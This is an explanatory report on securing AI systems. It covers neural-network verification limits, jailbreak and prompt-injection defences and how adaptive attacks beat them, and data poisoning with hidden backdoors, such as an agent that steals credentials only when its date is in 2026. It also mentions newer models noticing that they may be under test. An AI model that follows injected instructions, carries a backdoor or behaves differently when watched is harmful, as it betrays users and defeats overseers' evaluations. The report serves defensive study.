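A proof covers only changes within a set limit, and that limit can be very narrow. One set of problems in VNN-COMP concerns indoor robots whose camera moves slightly. The tools solved nearly all of these in 2025, but the permitted movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre. Some methods certify classifiers against a patch of limited size, which is closer to a sticker on a road sign, but the defender must choose the size in advance and an attacker can use a larger patch.

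Certified accuracy is also measured on a set of test images. A new image from the road has no guarantee unless the system runs the verifier on it. If the verifier proves that the label stays the same throughout a given radius around that image, an attacker who made a change smaller than that radius cannot have altered the label. The label may still be wrong, because the network may have misclassified the original image.

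The specification can be incomplete as well. The ten ACAS Xu properties describe sensible advice in certain situations, and a network could satisfy them all and still let two aircraft collide in a situation that none of them covers. Whether aircraft collide also depends on the sequence of instructions and on how the aircraft respond, which a sister competition, ARCH-COMP, examines. Sasaki and colleagues explain in its 2026 report that VNN-COMP checks the network alone, while ARCH-COMP checks how a system containing a network behaves over time. Neither kind of proof helps if an attacker falsifies the sensor readings, because a collision-avoidance network will then give correct advice for the false aircraft position it receives.

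The network in the proof may also differ from the one deployed. Verifiers often assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and different chips round differently. In 2025 the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026 they fixed the software version used to check counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results in borderline cases can still depend on how a network is run. Compressing a network to fit a car's chip changes it much more than rounding does, so the manufacturer would need to verify the compressed version.

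Finally, the verifier may be wrong. Talluri mentions a study that found bugs in three established verifiers by giving them problems with hidden counterexamples. The 2025 competition included 50 such problems, none of which had a valid proof. The tools NeuralSAT and CORA reported proofs for 12 and 18 of them, respectively. Only alpha-beta-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its team had designed the test.

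On the CIFAR-100 problems, a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 out of 200, while alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 of NNV's reported proofs conflicted with a counterexample. This may be because NNV includes a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probable answers. NNV lost no points and came first on this set under the stricter of two rules for accepting counterexamples. Under the other rule, which allowed for rounding, the organisers counted 19 of its results as wrong.

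Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, is a new reason for caution. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so an AI model wrote much of a program meant to verify other AI models. This would matter less if verifiers had to produce proofs that a small, separate program could check, much as seL4's developers did for their kernel. Kaulen and colleagues list such a requirement as a long-term goal for the competition.

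## Defending language models and agents against hostile text

Verifiers cannot yet handle large language models, so developers train and filter these models and measure how often attacks still succeed. Results have improved a good deal since 2025. When testers replay stored attacks, with 15 attempts per scenario, leading models of 2026 follow a malicious instruction hidden in outside material roughly 2% to 9% of the time. But attackers who study a defence before choosing their attack have usually succeeded far more often than stored attacks do, and only some of the newest figures come from testers who did this.

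The danger is greatest for agents, language models that can use tools to take actions such as sending emails, running commands or changing records. A hidden instruction can make a chatbot give a bad answer, which the user may notice, but an agent can carry out the instruction before anyone checks.

### Training a model to refuse

To teach a model to refuse, the developer gives it both harmful and harmless requests, scores its answers, and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A refusal scores well if the request is harmful and badly if it is harmless. Without the harmless requests, the model would learn to refuse too often, for example when a nurse asks how much paracetamol is dangerous.

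Because the model learns from examples, it may comply when a request looks unlike any of them. Jailbreakers present the request as fiction, spread it over several messages or claim an authority they don't have. These methods may keep working because, according to the theorem by Wolf and colleagues, behaviour that training has made very rare can still appear after a few well-chosen sentences.

Developers therefore attack their own models during training, as the makers of robust image classifiers do. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to find prompts that defeat a model, then trains the model to resist them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests of its flagship model, describes two kinds of jailbreak test. One uses a fixed set of prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier OpenAI models. Astra refused most of them and its predecessors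 did worse, but the comparison is biased in Astra's favor because the prompts were selected for defeating those earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges this problem, and it took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training.

The other test is more convincing. The attackers converse with the model and adjust to its answers, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts they are allowed. Astra did better than earlier models here too, against attackers quite different from those in its training. Both tests leave out the classifiers that OpenAI adds to the product, so they measure only the effect of the training.

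Newer models don't always refuse malicious requests more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without its extra safeguards. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and borderline security work but refused malicious requests least often.

### Ranking instructions by source

Refusal training doesn't help much against prompt injection, because the injected instruction may be harmless in itself. Forwarding a file, for example, is fine if the user asked for it. The defense depends on identifying who gave the instruction, but a language model has no fixed boundary between its instructions and outside text.

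Developers can train the model to treat text differently according to its source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the developer's message above the user's, and the user's above text from tools and web pages. They generated training examples in which lower-ranked text contained an instruction. The model was trained to follow the instruction if it fitted the higher-ranked ones, and to answer as though it were absent if it conflicted with them. StruQ, a stricter method from 2024, puts the request and the data in separate marked sections and trains the model to ignore every instruction in the data section.

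In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranked instructions. It resisted 99.79% of injections in outside content, up from 96.23%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the previous generation also resisted direct attacks better than attacks through tools and external content.

The model follows this ranking only because it was trained to, though, and an attacker can try to make outside text look as if it came from a higher-ranked source. Ranking by source also fails when legitimate and malicious instructions have the same source. For example, an agent that reads hospital discharge letters and books the follow-up appointments has to act on "repeat the blood test in two weeks", an instruction in outside text. If an attacker has added "cancel the cardiology appointment" to the same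 letter, both sentences have the same rank, and the agent has to judge which one a doctor would have written.

### Marking untrusted text

Developers can also defend a model by changing its prompt, which takes fewer resources than changing its parameters. In spotlighting, the developer adds markers to the prompt that separate trusted from untrusted text, and tells the model which part to obey. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting together with a separate detector. In prompt sandwiching, the developer repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the real task comes last.

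Both methods assume that an injection distracts the model from its task. An attacker can instead make the malicious action look like a necessary step in that task. Repeating the task then does little to stop the attack, because the model is still working on that task.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

Developers can also run separate models that read the conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the best-documented example, a system built to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer many forbidden questions.

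The developers begin with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content they want to permit and forbid. A language model then generates many example conversations for each category, and the developers vary these to resemble known evasion tactics. They train two classifiers on the results, adding many harmless conversations to reduce false alarms. One classifier reads the user's input, and the other reads the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. To fool the output classifier, for example by having the model disguise its answer, attackers usually have to put instructions in the prompt, where the input classifier may catch them. When the threat changes, the developers can edit the constitution and generate new training data.

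In Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They added about 24% to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

The output classifier checked answers without the questions that prompted them. It could therefore miss a harmful list of ingredients if the user and the model had agreed on innocent-sounding code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a successor that checks each answer together with the preceding conversation. Because this takes more computation, a lighter first stage screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the full classifier. If the full check takes 100 units of computation, the lighter one takes 2, and one exchange in 50 looks suspicious, the average falls from 100 units to 4. Perez and Sharma report a 40-fold reduction compared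 with running the full classifier on every exchange.

They also use linear probes. A probe takes the model's internal signals, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total suggests that the model is dealing with forbidden material. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the signals. Because it draws on the model's own computation, it may also avoid one of the limits that Ball and colleagues proved, which applies to filters that must judge a prompt with much less computation than the model.

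The new system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is a good result, but it does not show how many attacks obtained some of the answers, and Anthropic's own researchers designed the test.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards passed some queries on risky subjects to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. The company has since narrowed them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks about 55% less than Fable 5.1. The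 new safeguards are equally robust by Anthropic's own assessment.

Anthropic also has recent Claude models assess their own conversations after they have answered and flag harmful ones for later investigation. On Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. This helps find repeat offenders, but it can't protect a patient if the harmful answer has already reached an infusion pump.

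A classifier trained on forbidden subjects can learn to recognise instructions for making a nerve agent, because they are dangerous in nearly any context. A hospital can't rely on such a classifier to catch a wrong dose, because "Give 50 mg" may be right for one patient and fatal for another, and the wording is the same in both cases.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions re-tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the researchers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

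They argue that the original tests were too easy. Many used a fixed list of old attacks designed for other defences. Others used a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence being tested.

Nasr and colleagues instead used a loop in which the attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to succeeding, and uses the best to propose new ones. In the search version, a language model rewrites the most promising candidates over many generations. In the reinforcement-learning version, training also updates the attacking model so that it writes better attacks. A third version follows gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do, but this is unreliable for text. The researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 human attackers.

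| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95%, over 95%, 98% |
| Training on attack examples | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
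| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tested, 95% |

Stored attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks. RPO uses an optimised prompt to prevent harmful answers, while Circuit Breakers trains the model. Most of the other ten defences target prompt injection.

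The attacks that worked on the trained models mostly imitated messages from the developer, an expected weakness in a learned ranking. Nasr and colleagues compare this with the history of image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed and only training that kept generating new attacks gave real robustness. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red takes the latter approach.

The detectors failed because many successful injections looked like routine office notes. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary mail. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

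Data Sentinel and MELON rely on secret checks. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text, and flags the text if the model doesn't repeat the word. The attackers got round this by redefining the task instead of replacing it, so the model still repeated the word. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction must have come from the outside text. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about this check, and 95% of the time with information about how it worked. Secrecy therefore gave some protection, but not enough to rely on.

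On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence that has withstood only automated attacks is therefore hard to trust.

The study's attackers had plenty of computing power, and in the tests of detectors they could see the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker may not get. The results therefore don't show that every defence is worthless. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer, since they stop unsophisticated attacks and use few resources. The success rates come from different tests, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't make it the best of the 12 defences. The study did not test Constitutional Classifiers.

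### A public competition against AI agents

For *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues (2025) let the public attack 22 working agents, built on leading models, in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants competed for prize money on the security firm Gray Swan's website. In one example, an attacker needed several messages to get a medical assistant to look up and disclose another patient's records.

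Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 of them, about one in 30, made an agent break its rules. That rate isn't the chance that an agent will fail, because the total includes beginners' attempts and many repeats by people refining an idea, and a thief may need only one success.

In a follow-up, Zou and colleagues collected strong attacks from the contest into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all of the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, so an attacker can practise on a model that nobody is monitoring. Larger and more capable models were not much more robust, so in 2025 a hospital couldn't assume that the most capable model was also the most secure.

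### The developers' newest figures

Developers now publish success rates for injection attacks in their system cards, but the tests differ so much that most of the numbers can't be compared. The table groups results that come from the same test. An attack counts as successful if at least one of the permitted attempts works.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's older benchmark | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
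| Newer set, 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Newer set, 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Newer set, 1,130 attacks | Muse Spark (Meta) | 15 | 16.5% |
| Newer set, 1,130 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% |
| Newer set, 1,810 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| Newer set, 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% |

The Opus 4.5 results date from late 2025 and come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results on 1,130 attacks from Anthropic's July system card. Anthropic developed that test with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes, according to TechFeed. It covers 28 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen. Gray Swan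 also ran the test with 1,810 attacks, and OpenAI published the results. An outside firm was therefore involved in all of these tests, but Anthropic and OpenAI, which published the figures, each had an interest in how its own models compared. The rates for competitors' models on the 1,130 attacks, those for Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol, come from Anthropic.

The table's rates for Opus 5 (2.0%) and Astra (8.5%) aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both of the newer sets and did worse on the larger one, so that set was probably harder. Sol's results allow a rough comparison. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on one set, and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's on the other. This suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant, but results from two different sets of attacks can't settle it.

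Most of the progress within each test looks real. Astra's rate is less than a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's on the same attacks, and Opus 5's is less than half of Opus 4.8's. But Sol hardly improved on GPT-5.5, which scored 20.8%. The older benchmark gives the best evidence of change since 2025. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded within ten attempts a third of the time, and by mid-2026 Claude models resisted them so well that Anthropic retired the test. Some of that gain may come from training on similar attacks, which would help less against new ones.

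OpenAI's measured improvement depended heavily on the attacker. In its internal tests, which used GPT-Red, the failure rate on outside content fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement was about threefold. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to robustness, because OpenAI had trained Astra against the same family of automated attackers that it used in the internal tests.

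Even Gray Swan's figures may understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. The 1,810 attacks came from contests held in early 2026, before Astra's release, so nobody designed them to target Astra.

Results also vary with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a coding test in February 2026. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, at least one of 200 attacks succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attacks succeeded in a coding test, or 2.09% with safeguards. The newer model may have been weaker, or Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool may have been stronger in the later test.

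Anthropic had professional attackers try 129 web environments that it had kept out of training. VentureBeat reports that they hijacked Opus 4.8 at a rate of 31% before safeguards. With Opus 5, the rate across 129 browser scenarios was zero, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is the most impressive figure in any of the cards, but "solved" is too strong. If the scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, zero successes in 129 would show only that the true rate is below about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. Future attackers will also be able to study the model first.

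Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in Opus 5.5's card, but warns that the newer model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the newest Claude models, remarked more often than other recent Claude models that they might be in a test. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

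These comparisons don't include Google's Gemini 4. The latest public Gemini rate seems to be for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which followed 29.6% of injections in a May 2026 benchmark, compared with 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both figures come from *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page on Wizwand, which collects benchmark results.

### Prompt injection in medicine

Clinical researchers have tested how prompt injections affect medical advice. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Lee and colleagues simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They ran 216 conversations across 12 scenarios with different degrees of possible harm. Half of the conversations included injected text meant to make the model recommend an unsafe or unsuitable treatment.

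The model gave the attacker's recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), and in 75 of them it still did so when the conversation continued. The attack was almost as successful in the most dangerous scenarios, where it worked in 33 of 36 conversations. These scenarios included recommending drugs that cause severe birth defects, such as thalidomide, to a pregnant woman.

Lee and colleagues also tried three larger models on a pregnancy scenario, with five conversations each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the harmful advice in all five, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in four. Five conversations per model are far too few to estimate a precise rate, but they show that the problem wasn't confined to small, cheap models.

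Injections can also reach a model through an image. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Vision Language Models in Oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2025) reports 594 attacks on four models that accept images, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some attacks hid the instruction in the medical image itself, in writing that a person would probably overlook. All four models were vulnerable, and the attacks could make them miss a tumour plainly visible in the scan. A radiologist who also looks at the scan may catch the mistake, but if a clinic uses the model to decide which scans a radiologist sees first, that patient could be left waiting.

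All of these models are now out of date, and the newest ones would probably do better. The developers' tests do not show how much better, because they cover other kinds of harm. Gray Swan's scenarios for Astra cover data theft, destruction of data, system compromise and unauthorised payments. They do not cover a false statement that a liver looks healthy, and a model trained to resist the attacks they do cover may still make one.

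## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

An attacker who poisons training data can act months before the model is finished, whereas prompt injection requires getting text into the finished model. In tests on language models with up to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of how much clean text the models were trained on. Scanners now find most of the backdoors that researchers plant as tests, but cryptographers have proved that a dishonest developer can build some that no practical test will find.

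### How a backdoor gets into a model

Suppose an attacker slips 200 tumour scans into a hospital's training collection of 100,000. As in the earlier example, each is marked with a white square and labelled "healthy". At first the model classifies these scans as tumours, so its loss on them is high. Apart from the square, they look like the correctly labelled tumour scans, so the easiest way for the training algorithm to reduce the loss is to make the model link the square to "healthy". No other scans contain the square, so this hardly affects the model's output on them.

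Tests on new scans won't reveal the backdoor, because none of them has the square. Testing on 10,000 scans set aside from the original collection wouldn't reveal it either. About 20 of them would have the square, but they would also have the false label, so the backdoored answer would count as correct.

An attacker can also tamper with a component that developers download, such as a pre-trained model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware, which standard scanning tools can look for, but poisoned weights are just numbers and contain no code for those tools to find.

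*SilentCall* (2026) shows what a dangerous backdoor might look like. The researchers fine-tuned an agent on pairs of conversations. The poisoned copy in each pair differed from the clean one only in having a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent login credentials to an attacker. The agent then stole credentials only when its system date was in 2026. A buyer who tested it in December 2025 with the real date would have found nothing wrong.

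### A fixed number of documents

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they are trained on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

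The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

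The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens the largest model was trained on. One person could plausibly put 250 pages on the web. If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the training data, a share used in earlier work, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

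Producing gibberish was a nearly harmless behaviour that an operator would notice at once. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Their fine-tuning experiments came closer to a real danger. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and it scored about as well on standard tests as a model trained only on clean data.

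The study does not show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial chatbot. Developers train a model much further before releasing it, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage would survive that training. A more complicated behaviour may also need more examples. *SilentCall* shows that fine-tuning can install a complicated, harmful behaviour in an agent, but the attacker in that study controlled the fine-tuning data.

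### False medical facts

Poisoning can also do harm without a trigger, by teaching a model falsehoods. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They implanted false medical information in a popular collection of training text, according to a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

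Researchers testing data poisoning on the Pile, a collection of training data that includes medical papers, used AI to write 150,000 false articles within 24 hours. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%. The researchers also showed that an attacker could hide fake articles in a website's code, where visitors wouldn't see them but a program collecting training data might.

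NYU Langone, the New York hospital system whose researchers led the work, says the most popular open-source benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. A hospital that chose a model by its benchmark scores would therefore have had no warning.

The team proposed checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. If the model recommends a drug for a disease and the graph contains no such link, the software flags the answer. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, so about 8% would still get through. The check's usefulness also depends on how often it flags good advice, which this figure doesn't measure. Unlike a search for backdoors, the check works without anyone knowing how the model came to be wrong.

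The poisoned share of the training data was about six times the share that was enough to poison the largest model Souly and colleagues tested. Their result suggests that the number of false articles may matter more than their share of the data, but nobody seems to have tested this for medical facts, where many true articles contradict the false ones.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

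In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked what a dishonest developer could hide from a customer. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out how to change the last few digits of any requested amount so that the model approves the loan, and it can sell this service to applicants.

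One way to build such a backdoor is with digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private key, which creates a signature for a message, and a public key, which checks it. The company adds a routine to the model that treats some low-order digits of the application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the routine changes the decision. Otherwise, the original model decides. Without the private key, nobody can find, in any practical amount of time, an application on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing several doctored applications doesn't help anyone make a new one.

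A bank that could inspect the model might notice the routine, so Goldwasser and colleagues also found a way to hide a backdoor from inspection. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and changes only the random numbers the algorithm uses. The replacements contain a hidden pattern but look random to anyone without the key. Even if the bank examines the model, the data and the random numbers, it cannot tell whether there is a backdoor.

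The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding a group of points, all connected to one another, that someone has hidden in a large random graph. It covers two simple kinds of model, including neural networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, but not the deep networks used in cars or chatbots.

The result also limits which models can be certified as robust. Every input to a model with such a backdoor has a close neighbour that gets a different answer, so a sound verifier can't certify the model as robust. If an efficient verifier could certify the honestly trained version, it would distinguish the two models, which the theorem rules out. So for any training method that allows undetectable backdoors, efficient and sound verifiers can't certify honestly trained models either.

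All of this assumes that the attacker trains the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that someone who can only add poisoned examples to another developer's data is in a much weaker position. If training on 250 labelled examples teaches a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with 250 such examples can train a model to recognise it in the same way, so a trigger rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the poisoned model. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument.

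However, Kaneko's defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a hospital that suspects its model has one usually has no such examples. The theorem shows that the defender can work out the rule from enough examples, but it doesn't provide a way to find the first one.

### Searching for triggers

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called TrojAI on this problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but works best on small models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find the input that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computation but was arguably more successful in the programme's contests.

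Trying every possible trigger is infeasible for text. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token sequences, and testing 1,000 a second would take about 850 years. Microsoft's scanner narrows the search by exploiting the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples. Researchers can get a model to output fragments of these examples by prompting it with the special markers that normally structure a chat. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the technical paper on the scanner, reports that the fragments often include the trigger itself.

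The scanner picks out suspicious strings from the leaked text and tests how the model reacts to each. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much less random. Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact string. In some models a single token is enough, and the example above has only 30,000 tokens to try.

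The table compares the scanner with three other detectors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for unusual changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks add-ons for image generators. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) monitors the internal signals of models that handle both images and text. Its rates are calculated over individual inputs, while the others' are calculated over whole models or add-ons.

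| Detector | Backdoors or triggers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed-output backdoors | 36 of 41 (87.8%) | 0 of 13 |
| Weight changes, after a correction | All | 0 of 6 |
| *TokenScanner* | 96.55% | 10.95% |
| Internal signals, matching images and text | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 9.93% |
| Internal signals, refusing requests | 500 of 500 | 2.6% |

The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Zero false alarms on 13 clean models is encouraging, but the sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. The method based on weight changes originally raised false alarms on two of six clean models because their developers had trained them with a different setting.

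False alarms matter a lot when backdoors are rare. If one add-on in 1,000 had a backdoor, a website that scanned 10,000 add-ons with TokenScanner's detection and false-alarm rates would catch nine or ten of the ten bad ones. It would also flag about 1,094 good ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

Detection is also harder when the trigger is a topic or a situation instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times to see whether it would leak its poisoning data, and only one sample related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal signals when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more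 realistic settings.

Filters that look for prompt injections are little help against backdoors, because a trigger can be an ordinary word. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested several scanners on prompts containing trigger words and found that they caught almost none. However, one scanner designed to detect gibberish caught 70% of the prompts in which the trigger was a look-alike letter from another alphabet.

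Some models also have weaknesses that work like backdoors although nobody planted them. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans and give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut too, so a scanner's warning about one may still be useful, even though it doesn't prove sabotage.

### Retraining on trusted data

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it by continuing to train the model on clean data. When Souly and colleagues tried this on their language-switching models, the attack slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. But in work by Anthropic that Microsoft cites, several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training.

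A more targeted method disturbs the model's internal signals in ways that tend to bring out bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, even when the defenders didn't know the trigger.

The developer still has to check that the backdoor is gone. If they know the trigger, they can test whether it still works, but otherwise a clean test result doesn't show whether retraining removed the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean.

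### Signed models and records of origin

Software companies protect their supply chains partly by signing programs, and AI developers can sign models the same way. The developer computes a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one parameter, and signs it with a private key. The user recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that does this for models of any size and format.

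Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that a signature reveals tampering after training. It would stop an attacker from swapping a hospital's model for another during the download. It does not protect against training data that was poisoned before the developer signed the model, and a dishonest developer can also produce a valid signature.

Records of origin can cover the earlier stages. In 2023 Google proposed applying SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built, to machine learning. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry coalition CoSAI, proposes tamper-proof records about models. If such records listed the training data, a developer who learned that a website had served poisoned pages could find out which models were trained on them. But the records show only where a document came from, and a page from a reputable source may still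 be poisoned. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

Conventional software offers a stronger check. If a company publishes its source code and makes its build process repeatable, anyone can rebuild the program and compare the result with the company's version bit by bit. A difference may mean that somebody tampered with the build, and reviewers can check the source code itself for anything malicious.

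Repeating a large model's training would be extremely expensive, and small rounding differences between chips could make the new model differ from the original even if the process was followed faithfully. Even an exact match would not rule out a backdoor, because the same poisoned documents would produce it again. Reading the training data is the closest equivalent to reading a program's source code, but one person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need roughly 1,500 years to get through the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model.

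Rebuilding the model with the same tampered random numbers would also reproduce the hidden backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. They suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together, and that the supplier then prove mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The customer also has to know exactly which algorithm to ask for, and a hospital paying for the supplier's expertise usually doesn't know this.

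## Designing the system so that a manipulated model does little harm

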